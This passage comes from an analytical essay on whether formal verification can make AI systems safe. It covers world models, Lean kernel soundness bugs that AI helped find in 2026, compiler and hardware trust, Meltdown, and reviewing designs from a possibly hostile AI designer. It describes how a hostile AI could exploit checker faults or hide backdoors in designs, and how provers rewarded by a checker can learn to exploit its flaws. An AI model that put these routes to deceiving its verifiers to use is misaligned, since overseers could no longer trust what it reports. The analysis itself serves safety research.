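Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that these proposals would not produce strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term. The first limitation he gives is that proofs concern symbols, not physical things. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the atmosphere, the parachute or a short circuit in the computer.

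Dickson says about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. He adds that self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they will not crash, despite heavy investment by companies, and that somebody would already be selling such proofs if they were practical.

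Omohundro replied that physicists already know the relevant laws. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that current theory describes everything in ordinary experience, up to energies of about 10^11 electronvolts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers have also derived or measured the rules for larger things, from fluids to ball bearings, and these rules can be written in a language such as Lean.

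Another participant objected that there is no general way to get from the lowest level of description to the higher ones. An engineer simplifies optical fibre and friction differently, and usually relies on measurements to know which simplifications will work. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would not know what kinds of ice form under pressure. A third participant defended the physics, arguing that scientists generally know what each simplification leaves out, but said they probably agreed with the pessimism about formal verification.

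The two sides were partly answering different questions. Carroll claims that no everyday experiment would contradict the basic laws. That can be true even if nobody can calculate what the laws imply for a glass of water, but a verifier needs that calculation. To reach level 4 on the scale of world models, engineers would have to prove that each simplification is sound, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect the computation required to be immense.

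Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. His example was a weight on an ideal spring, whose position *x* and acceleration *a* satisfy *ma* = −*kx*, where *m* is the mass and *k* is the stiffness. If *v* is its speed, its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

The energy changes at the rate *mva* + *kxv* = *v*(*ma* + *kx*), which is zero because *ma* = −*kx*. So *E* stays constant, and since ½*kx*² cannot exceed *E*, the weight never moves further than √(2*E*/*k*) from the centre. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the limit is 10 centimetres. This is an invariant, like the one that kept neighbouring valves from opening together.

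Few things people worry about are as simple as an ideal spring. Another commenter thought such shortcuts were very unlikely for a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of such systems is hard to predict in detail, and proposed proving that they stay within set limits.

Work in aviation shows how much can currently be proved about a physical system. In 2015 a team published proofs about part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The proofs cover the movement of aircraft, so Dickson slightly overstates his case when he claims that no formal results exist about physically deployed systems. But they assume that the aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults, which supports his broader point.

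### A virus that nobody can simulate

The second limitation Dickson identifies is that the gravest threats are too complicated to model. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesisers, which build DNA to order, to run only with a proof of safety. Dickson argued that you would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to predict precisely what it would do. He describes a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that modelled 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

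He thinks misinformation would be harder still. The designer of a chatbot cannot know whether a reader will ignore an answer or put it in a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context. A proof that the chatbot never misinforms anyone would need a model of the mind of every person who might encounter its answers.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made the same criticism of the DNA proposal in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular software testing tool, and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates claim too much. He said that proving that DNA is safe for people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what all of the DNA in a human body does.

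One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. They mention synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is a much easier requirement. Given a list of known dangerous sequences, the specification could be:

for every order *s*, if *s* is on the list, the machine does not make *s*.

The control program only has to compare strings of letters, so a proof about it requires no knowledge of biology. Writing the list still requires that knowledge.

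The reply is right about this example, but others had made the stronger claim before Dickson. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of designs that would have to be provably safe for humans, and Dickson quotes a passage from Dalrymple and colleagues about keeping the risk of harmful applications below a stated bound. The easier requirement also leaves a larger gap, because a list can name only a tiny fraction of the 4^100, or about 10^60, possible DNA sequences of just 100 letters. A designer who knows the list can look for something harmful that isn't on it.

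Omohundro agreed that nobody can currently tell from a sequence whether it is harmful. He proposed reversing the rule, so that a synthesiser would make only sequences that a recognised body has approved with a digital signature. This closes the gap in the machine's instructions, but it also rejects nearly every possible sequence, including a great many harmless ones. The body would still have to make the hard judgement about which sequences are safe. The proof would establish that the machine obeys the body's decisions, which would be a considerable improvement on synthesisers that make whatever anyone orders.

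A second reply to Dickson was that the framework does not demand certainty, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm and a verifier can prove an upper limit on it. Dickson answered that proving a 1% limit on the chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest when a single failure could be a catastrophe and people are trying to cause one. He also suspected that proving even a weak limit would take almost as much modelling as proving a strong one. His suspicion seems right for a new virus, where the difficulty is knowing what the virus does. It seems less convincing for equipment with a long record of failures, such as a pump, because engineers can estimate the chance of a breakdown without modelling every atom.

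### What nobody can measure

Dickson's third limitation is that, even with a perfect set of laws, people cannot measure the initial conditions in enough detail. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole. The map took years and filled 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct errors by hand. At the same level of detail, a map of a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes and describe only that brain at one moment.

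Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer those facts from data, with cautious allowances for error. Dickson complained that such a large difficulty deserved more than a footnote.

How much an inaccurate model matters depends on whether small errors grow. A spring with slightly more energy than the engineer measured moves only slightly further, so the engineer can allow for the error with a small margin. In a chaotic system such as the weather, errors grow. If an error doubles every day, a measurement accurate to one part in a million is useless after about 20 days, because 2^20 is about a million. An instrument a thousand times more precise would add only about ten days. A proof about such a system must either cover a short period or use a specification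 so loose that the details don't matter.

Bridges, pumps and heaters mostly belong to the first kind because engineers deliberately build things whose behaviour does not depend on details they cannot measure, but nobody designed the human body or the world economy that way.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this guarantee falls to 37% after a million steps, or less than 12 days. The bound on ε must also hold in the worst case, since a hostile designer would steer towards situations where the model is wrong.

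They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. This shows less than it seems to, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan and can adjust it along the way. A verifier has to rule out every harmful plan in advance, using a model that people can audit.

The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. But Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

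He describes four levels: the properties that people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each step down can introduce a mismatch. Even arithmetic can differ between a proof and a computer. In ordinary mathematics, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 is 1, but in the 64-bit floating-point format that most programs use, it is 0, because the format cannot represent 10^16 + 1. Hatfield-Dodds warns that conclusions about an AI model are irrelevant if they treat its numbers as exact. This is too sweeping, since a proof can include a limit on the rounding errors. However, somebody has to remember to include it.

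Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if it becomes easier to examine. An expert can read a one-line formula for a heater's temperature and ask about coats, but could not find the same assumption in a million learned parameters. The factory can also write the world model itself, whereas the untrusted designer writes the program. This advantage disappears when the model has to be so large that only another AI can build it, as is usually the case for the threats Dickson lists. People need threat modelling either way, because they have to know what could go wrong before they can put it in a specification.

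Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary verified software can replace general AI. He expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, which leaves risks that the proofs do not cover. He doesn't think building only tools that answer questions would help much either, because someone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out.

### A bridge and a harmless program

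Omohundro's favourite comparison is with bridges. There are about five million of them, and they collapse so rarely that a failure makes the news. Engineers follow a design code, a set of rules about loads, materials and shapes. If somebody writes those rules in Lean, an AI can submit a design with a proof that it complies.

A single rule might concern a beam 10 metres long with a load of 400 kilonewtons, about 40 tonnes, at its centre. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the greatest bending moment is

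400 × 10 / 4 = 1,000 kilonewton-metres.

If a beam must carry a load of 1,000 units and the design code requires it to withstand one and a half times as much, the checker confirms that its rated strength is at least 1,500 units. Nobody has to simulate the steel atom by atom, because the rating is based on a century of tests.

A critic replied that design codes work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and put the weakness somewhere the rules do not cover. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and saw this as a reason to write better rules. A proof of compliance would still catch a designer who broke the existing rules, as dishonest builders do, but it would not show that the bridge is safe.

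The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed in 2024, killing six people, after a container ship lost electrical power and struck one of its piers. Omohundro asked whether the bridge's designers could have anticipated such a collision in the 1970s, and whether an adversary could cause one deliberately. Another participant wondered how anyone would prove that a ship will not lose power. The proof is impossibly long in a model based on fundamental physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources are treated as never failing. The right level of detail is somewhere in between, and no theorem shows where. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and that the aim is to limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do.

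Proving that a program does no harm to anything, anywhere, is harder than verifying the bridge. One commenter, who likes proof-carrying code, considered it realistic to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The commenter then imagined proving that the same program never triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Each message to the server might be ordinary, and only the particular sequence would do the damage. To rule this out, the world model would have to contain the code of every machine the program might ever reach, including undiscovered bugs. Biological harm would be much harder to rule out, because nobody has the source code for living things.

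Omohundro's approach avoids part of this difficulty by focusing mainly on proving that infrastructure can withstand attack, and much less on proving that an AI would never attack it. The owner of the database can try to prove that no sequence of messages will break it, using only the server's code and a model of the machine it runs on. Such a proof holds against every program, whoever wrote it. Engineers could in principle do this for databases, power stations and synthesisers, one at a time, by replacing what they cannot verify, but they cannot replace the human immune system or the people who read what a chatbot writes.

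## The checker, compiler and hardware that must still be trusted

The factory has a proof that min(80, 2*x*) never exceeds 80. Before the heater can use the program, a checker must check the proof correctly and a compiler must translate the program into machine code. Somebody then copies that code onto a processor, which must execute it as its manual describes. An error in any of these steps could send the heater 146 even though the theorem is true.

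The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict of "verified" to be reliable. It includes the specification and the world model, but also the checker and the software and hardware that run it, which people easily overlook. Metamath's checker has only 300 lines of Python, but it runs on a Python interpreter with hundreds of thousands of lines of C, under an operating system with millions more, on a processor that may have billions of transistors. A hostile designer could look for a fault in any of these layers that makes the checker accept a false proof, then write a proof that exploits it.

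### Small kernels and second checkers

Proof assistants such as Lean are much larger than Metamath's checker, so their developers split them in two. A large front end lets users write in convenient notation, searches for missing steps and translates the result into elementary logic. A small program called the kernel then checks every elementary step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who checks that the accounts balance without needing to know the business. A bug in the search software usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects the bad proof that results.

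Other people can also write their own kernels and run them on the same proof. Slides from Lean (2026) list the official kernel in C++, two independent ones in Rust and one in Lean itself, and note that disagreements between kernels expose bugs. Suppose each of two kernels has a 1% chance of containing a fault that a hostile designer could use. If the chances are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both kernels have such a fault. But if there is also a 1 in 500 chance that both teams make the same mistake, the chance that both kernels fail rises to about 21 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the shared mistake. A third kernel then helps only if its team avoids that mistake.

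### An invalid proof from a trained prover

In 2025 Lean's users discussed an invalid proof by DeepSeek Prover V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. The theorem itself was true. It says that if several non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least as large as how many of them there are (for example, 2 × ½ = 1, and 2 + ½ is more than 2). The model's proof left a crucial step to a command that only suggests what to try next. In the discussion, Jason Rute explained that DeepSeek's researchers had trusted the front end too much and that the kernel was not at fault. If the front end drops an unfinished theorem, the kernel reports no errors because it has received nothing to check.

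GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, described a deeper problem with how companies train such models. The model gets a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof. If the checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and training will then reinforce exploiting it. This can happen without hostile intent, and the trainers may not notice. GasStationManager proposed including some statements known to be false, since an accepted "proof" of one would reveal a flaw, but worried that discarding the models caught this way might leave only those that avoid the trap.

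GasStationManager also asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to read the invalid proof without using Lean. Both noticed the unfinished step, but they also rejected a different proof that Lean had accepted, because they could not follow its compressed commands. The models were therefore useful for finding errors but could not replace the kernel.

Rute was more optimistic and thought that a small amount of heavily inspected code, with standard tools to check the axioms and compare theorem statements, would prevent most such incidents, except for an ingenious attack on the kernel itself. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that the official tools of the time missed even a redefined "+". An author could make "+" mean multiplication and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0.

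### The faults that AI found in Lean in 2026

Attacks on the kernel itself followed in 2026. Release notes from Lean (2026) and reports by outside researchers describe the main faults.

| Date in 2026 | Fault, in general terms | In the logical kernel? | AI that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The runtime could reserve too little memory for a very large request | No | A Claude agent |
| 22 July | A hostile program running alongside the kernel could get a false proof accepted | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol |
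| 25 July | The kernel skipped a check on some nested definitions | Yes | AI assistance, model unnamed |
| 21 August | The result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes | OpenAI's internal models |
| 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether some expressions were logical statements | Yes | OpenAI's internal models |
| 21 August | An overflowing counter could corrupt memory | No, but it could lead the kernel to accept a false proof | OpenAI's internal models |
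| September | A routine for cutting up text misbehaved | No | GPT-5.6 |

The April fault was found during the attack on the verified zlib program. It was in the runtime, the unproved code that supplies every running Lean program with memory and other services. According to kirancodes.me, the researcher first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours. The flaw it found affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April.

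A false proof about the Collatz conjecture exposed the July fault in nested definitions. The conjecture, which nobody has settled, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would have proved that 146 ≤ 80. According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the fix came one hour after Gopinathan's report.

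Nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar had written one proof that exploited both the official kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda (Lean, 2026). A hostile designer can therefore get past two checkers by finding a bug in each, even if the bugs are unrelated.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is probably true of most bugs, but the second August fault is an exception. According to Lean (2026), nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, though a kernel called lean4lean probably would not have. Nanoda did catch the attacks based on the first August fault, and the memory fault didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

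How people run the check also matters. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, so a hostile author can interfere with the kernel from inside the same process. The developers recommend comparator, a tool that checks an exported copy of the proof instead. According to notes from Lean, this stops some of the attacks, but others survive the export and need an additional kernel to catch them. The August faults, according to Lean, require a deliberately constructed input. They hardly matter to a mathematician checking her own work, but a check meant to replace trust in the designer must withstand such input.

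Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, which the seL4 team used. Because of the text-handling fault described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean approved a few lines as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took Andrew Wiles years to prove. Those lines plainly made no sense, and reviewers, including Claude, could also tell that Kumar's Collatz proof relied on a cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet in which one side predicts that, within a year, a false proof of this kind will survive both human and AI scrutiny. The trick would be much easier to hide in a proof that nobody can read.

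### Checkers with proofs of their own

The checker can also be verified. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel, lean4lean, and proofs about parts of it. The work exposed a soundness bug, which the developers then fixed. Kumar's company uses Candle, a verified checker that he helped write for another logic.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take a person more than four and a half years to read at 10,000 lines a day. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, according to Xataka.

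Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checkers on an inert export. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The theorem used a one-line definition that Alpöge had not written and that was already in the library. A bug would matter only if it got past all of these checkers, so the result deserves much more confidence than if only one had been used.

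Even a verified checker requires some trust. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker never accepts a contradiction must therefore assume something beyond the logic the checker uses. Another program has to check that proof, and a compiler has to turn the verified checker into machine code.

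### When the compiler changes the program

A compiler bug could drop the comparison with 80 from the heater program and leave machine code that always outputs 2*x*. The proof about the source code would still be valid, but it would not apply to the machine code the heater runs.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that every compiler they had tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning. Over three years, they had used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compared their outputs. They reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

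CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the behaviour of the source program, did far better. The tests found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes, as kirancodes.me also notes. By early 2011, the version under development was the only tested compiler in which Csmith could find no cases of wrong code, after about six years of processor time. One problem came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce invalid instructions, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected.

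The seL4 team instead used the ordinary compiler GCC. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein described tools for proving that the machine code matches the C code. If GCC compiles the kernel incorrectly, the proof fails for that copy. Necula and Lee's packet filters also remove the need to trust a compiler, because their proofs concern the machine code itself.

Companies sometimes disagree about which tools the word "verified" covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) announces five new vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. According to Symbolic Software, which is one side in a bitter dispute, CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code, but that it would like to know whether its code generation tools had introduced one. A fault in the finished library does the same damage to a customer wherever it arose.

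### A compiler that somebody has altered

Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, argued in a 1984 lecture that reading a program's source code cannot show that it is trustworthy, because an altered compiler can add hidden behaviour to the programs it compiles, including new copies of the compiler.

David Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which he set out most fully in his 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose the factory has the source code *S* of a compiler and a working copy *A*, which its supplier made by having *A* compile *S*. To check whether *A* corresponds to *S*, the factory finds a second compiler, *T*, from somebody else.

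1. Compile *S* with *T*. The result, *B*, contains different machine code from *A*, because *T* translates in its own way. But if *T* is faithful, *B* behaves as *S* prescribes.
2. Compile *S* again, this time with *B*. Call the result *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is faithful to *S*, then *A* and *B* are two versions of the same compiler. They must produce the same output from the same input, so *C* and *A* are identical. If *A* contains behaviour that is not in *S*, *C* lacks it and the two differ. This test works only if the compiler is deterministic, since even a date stamp in the output would cause a difference.

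The factory needs to trust only that *T* translates *S* correctly and doesn't contain an alteration that matches the one in *A*. *T* may otherwise be slow or full of bugs. Wheeler proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted, which the comparison exposed. A match shows only that the working copy corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to examine the source for flaws.

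### What the seL4 proof assumes about the machine

Even correct machine code needs a processor that does what the proof expects. The seL4 team publishes a list of its assumptions:

- The hardware works as documented, within its operating limits, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The hand-written assembly code is correct. The original Arm version had about 340 lines of it.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and leaves it in the right initial state.
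- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, such as network cards, are switched off or under the control of trusted software.
- For the proof that one program cannot learn another's secrets, the model includes every channel through which information can flow.

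The team acknowledges that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out time. The Meltdown attack, which researchers announced in January 2018, shows what that can hide:

1. A program asks for a secret byte that it has no permission to read.
2. The processor fetches the byte before it has finished checking permission. It uses the value to choose which of 256 places in the program's own memory to load into the cache.
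3. The permission check fails, and the processor discards the result.
4. The program times a read from each of the 256 places. The one in the cache responds much faster, and its position reveals the byte.

In a model that has registers and memory but no clock, step 3 undoes everything, so the secret is safe. On the real chip, the cache still holds a trace of the secret. Spectre uses the same kind of trace but induces another program to access the secret. A proof about the clockless model can be free of errors and still not rule out either attack.

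Modelling every delay would be hopeless, partly because chip makers don't publish them all. Heiser and colleagues have proposed an alternative called time protection, in which the kernel would give each program its own share of any hardware that affects timing, or reset that hardware before another program runs. A proof would then need to show only that one program leaves no trace in the hardware another uses, whatever the exact delays are. But this requires processors that can reliably reset such hardware, and the team found that existing ones could not fully do so.

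### The chip plant and the installed copy

The company that manufactures a chip can also change it after the designers have finished. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which somebody adds a tiny hidden capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, the capacitor gains a little charge, and once full it gives an attacker access to the system. A proof about the chip's design cannot reveal a component that isn't in the design, and ordinary tests would seldom repeat the instruction often enough to fill the capacitor.

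Installation is easier to check. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short number, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. The factory can compute the hash of the machine code it verified and compare it with the hash of the copy on the controller. Dozens of the people who checked the Riemann proof compiled it and got the same file. Xataka reports that an isolated rebuild at MIT matched byte for byte.

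If the controller reports the hash of its own software, altered software can return the expected value. Somebody therefore has to read the memory by a route that the altered software does not control. The result also applies only at the time of the reading, since an intruder could replace the code later.

### Hardware that detects tampering

Tegmark and Omohundro want the rule-checking devices in their proposal, which they call provably compliant hardware, to detect such intruders. A simple version for the factory would put a secret cryptographic key in a sealed controller and have the heater accept only commands signed with that key. If sensors detected someone opening the case, the controller would erase the key, and the heater would stay off.

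They suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, with a precise rule for when to warn other devices and when to erase data. In a laboratory, the same mechanism might destroy dangerous biological material. They acknowledge that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and they want the wider system to survive that. They also point out that anyone who wants to shut the factory down could set off the sensors on purpose.

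Some of this hardware protection already exists. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Apple's Secure Enclave and Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which keep secrets in a protected part of a processor. In 2018 researchers extracted secrets from Intel's version using Foreshadow, an attack closely related to Meltdown. They did not have to open the case, so sensors for drilling and unusual temperatures would not have detected the attack.

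To give the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want, the hardware would need several proofs. One would have to show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack up to a stated strength, and another that the controller always erases the key before the attacker can read it or cut the power. Tegmark and Omohundro note that somebody could alter the video from a single camera, so they propose comparing several sensors to make the readings more reliable. Engineers would also need a limit on the error from treating a physical device as a computation. The proof would have to cover the heater as well as the controller, since an intruder could bypass the sealed box and connect the heater directly to the mains.

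To guard against hidden components, Tegmark and Omohundro propose provably protected manufacturing and chips designed so that people can inspect them after production. Protected manufacturing requires a verified chip plant, whose own machines contain chips made elsewhere. Inspection seems more promising because it doesn't depend on the chip's history, but today's processors are so intricate that checking every transistor is impractical. Tegmark and Omohundro list most of this work as challenges for future researchers.

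### Who made the parts that remain

A factory that uses all the available checks no longer has to trust that the designer wrote the heater program correctly. It still depends on the programmers of a few proof checkers, the makers of a compiler or of the tool that checks its output, a chip designer, a chip plant and the factory's own technician. Any of them could be careless or dishonest, but most finished their work before the designer submitted anything, and they supply the same product to thousands of others. To help this designer, they would have had to plan for a heater they had never heard of. Their products also receive far more scrutiny than a single heater program would.

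This advantage depends on keeping the designer away from the trusted base, and AI makes that harder. Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, the neural network verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. If the same AI writes both the design and the checker, the factory must trust the AI again, unless somebody verifies the checker independently. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may not write the proof checker would have to extend to the compiler and chip layout software.

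An AI can also exploit a checker it had no part in writing. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the August faults using the company's models, and Lean's developers could fix them because he reported them. A hostile designer with the same models could have kept the faults secret and used them.

Tools made before an AI designer existed offer some protection against it. Wheeler's method needs only one independent compiler, and nobody could have altered a compiler on a disc from 2005 to help an AI that came two decades later. An old computer can also check proofs, but slowly. The Riemann proof took nanoda about 37 hours of processor time, so it would take more than four years on a machine a thousand times slower with enough memory. The heater's four-step proof would take well under a second on the same machine.

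## What people can find by inspecting a complex design

Most designs don't come with a proof like the heater program's, so people have to inspect them instead. Inspection is hardest when the designer understands the design far better than the inspector and may have hidden a flaw in it.

Suppose the factory buys a 5,000-line program to run all its heaters, and one of its engineers has a week to review it. The program has two faults. The first, which the designer hid, is that if a sensor gives eight particular readings in a row, the program sends the number 146 to that sensor's heater. The second is not hidden. An easily read line makes the program switch each heater's relay every 30 seconds, and because the relays last for about 100,000 switchings, they will fail after about five weeks.

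### Whether checking is easier than making

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses sudoku to show that some tasks are much easier to verify than to do, since solving a puzzle takes a long time but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. He adds that engineers need years to write the software behind a site like Instagram, while anybody can quickly verify that the site works. This is true only of some parts of working properly, because a visitor can see within a minute that the photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

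Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, has argued that checking is generally easier than making. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who disagrees, pointed out that writing a program that halts is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts. Christiano's reply was much like Omohundro's. If a customer asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he receives does, he can send it back. Christiano compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches high. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the customer can ask for a taller one.

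Christiano also argued that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. For the factory's program, a computer that tried a million sequences a second would need about 340 years to test every run of eight readings from 0 to 100. But if somebody tells the engineer which eight numbers to enter, she can see the 146 in a few seconds. Christiano expects that AI systems will often be the ones to point out such flaws.

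One reader objected that an AI could keep pointing out flaws and the designer could keep fixing them forever, without anyone learning that no flaws are left. A single example can show that a design has a flaw, but not that it has none. An AI critic that finds nine in ten honest mistakes would still be a great help, but further rounds with it won't reveal a flaw that a hostile designer has planted where the critic can't detect it.

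Evidence from the designer can make checking easier, as in proof-carrying code. Another reader gave the example of numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. It is easy to make one by multiplying two 300-digit primes, but nobody knows a practical way to recognise such a number from its digits alone. The maker can prove that the number is of this kind by revealing the two primes, but the factory's engineer has no such evidence.

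### Flaws that the reviewer does not know to look for

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) considers objects in his house, including his keyboard, chair and refrigerator. He expects that if he studied almost any of them closely, he would find that it made his life worse in some way he had not noticed, and that a better version would have been worth the extra cost. For example, he has often had a sore neck from a badly placed screen without realising why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He fears that if people delegate AI safety research to AI, the results will be flawed in the same way, because people don't know what to pay attention to.

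The wear on the relay is a fault of this kind. The engineer may check that the power never exceeds 80, that cold rooms get heat, and that the program sends nothing outside the factory. But if she doesn't know that relays wear out, she can read the line that sets the 30 seconds and see nothing wrong with it. A second week of reading would help only if it led her to learn that they do.

Wentworth also thinks that sudoku and similar puzzles give people the wrong intuition about checking. Computer scientists group these problems together because their solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking them is easier than solving them. Choosing the refrigerator that is best for him in the long run is a different kind of problem. Even if an AI gave him a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about what he values were correct.

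Several readers replied that he had shown only that checking is not always easy, not that it is harder than making. It is still easier to find out whether a chair is comfortable than to build one. This is a good reply when the designer is honest. An engineer who knows nothing about relays would probably have made the same mistake if she had written the program herself, so she loses nothing by buying it. But she would not have planted the fault that depends on eight readings. If the designer is hostile, she needs to know whether she can find what it hid, and knowing that 5,000 lines take longer to write than to read doesn't help her.

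Wentworth answered that if survival depends on even one property of an AI system that people cannot check, they cannot safely delegate the job of making that system safe. He was not claiming that most important properties are hard to check. A property can also be hard to check because problems take time to appear. One commenter listed zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil as ideas that looked good until people had built and used them, in some cases for decades.

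### Yudkowsky's claim about powerful designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that no output of an advanced AI is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world.

1. Sooner or later, somebody will build an AI that kills everyone, unless a more careful group first uses its own AI to do something drastic enough to prevent this. He calls this a pivotal act.
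2. People do not currently know how to carry out a pivotal act. An AI that could do so would have to use facts about the world that people don't know.
3. People who lack those facts cannot work out everything that the AI's plan would do.

He compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physical laws they had not discovered. He says he would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not demanding certainty.

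Suppose the factory's program also follows a new heating pattern that hardens steel in half the usual time, using an effect unknown to metallurgists. The engineer can confirm that the power stays below 80 and that today's steel is hard. She cannot tell from the code whether the steel will crack in five years, so Yudkowsky is right that reading alone would not be enough here. But people often come to understand discoveries they could not have made themselves. The designer could explain the effect, and metallurgists could test the explanation on small samples before anyone built a bridge with the steel.

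Yudkowsky goes too far when he writes that an AI whose plan people can fully understand must be much weaker than they are in that area. A chess player may be able to follow a winning combination that only a computer could find. His argument is more convincing when people can't test a plan on a small scale or wait for the results, and he expects a pivotal act to allow neither. Christiano doubts that a pivotal act is the only way to prevent disaster. If he is right, people could benefit from many less powerful designs, and Yudkowsky's claim doesn't show that people would be unable to check those.

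### Needless complexity as a warning sign

In another online discussion, a participant who works in cryptography argued that people have good tools for examining a superhuman AI's designs. One was to be suspicious of any solution that seems more complex than necessary, on the grounds that a malicious solution would always have unnecessary complexity.

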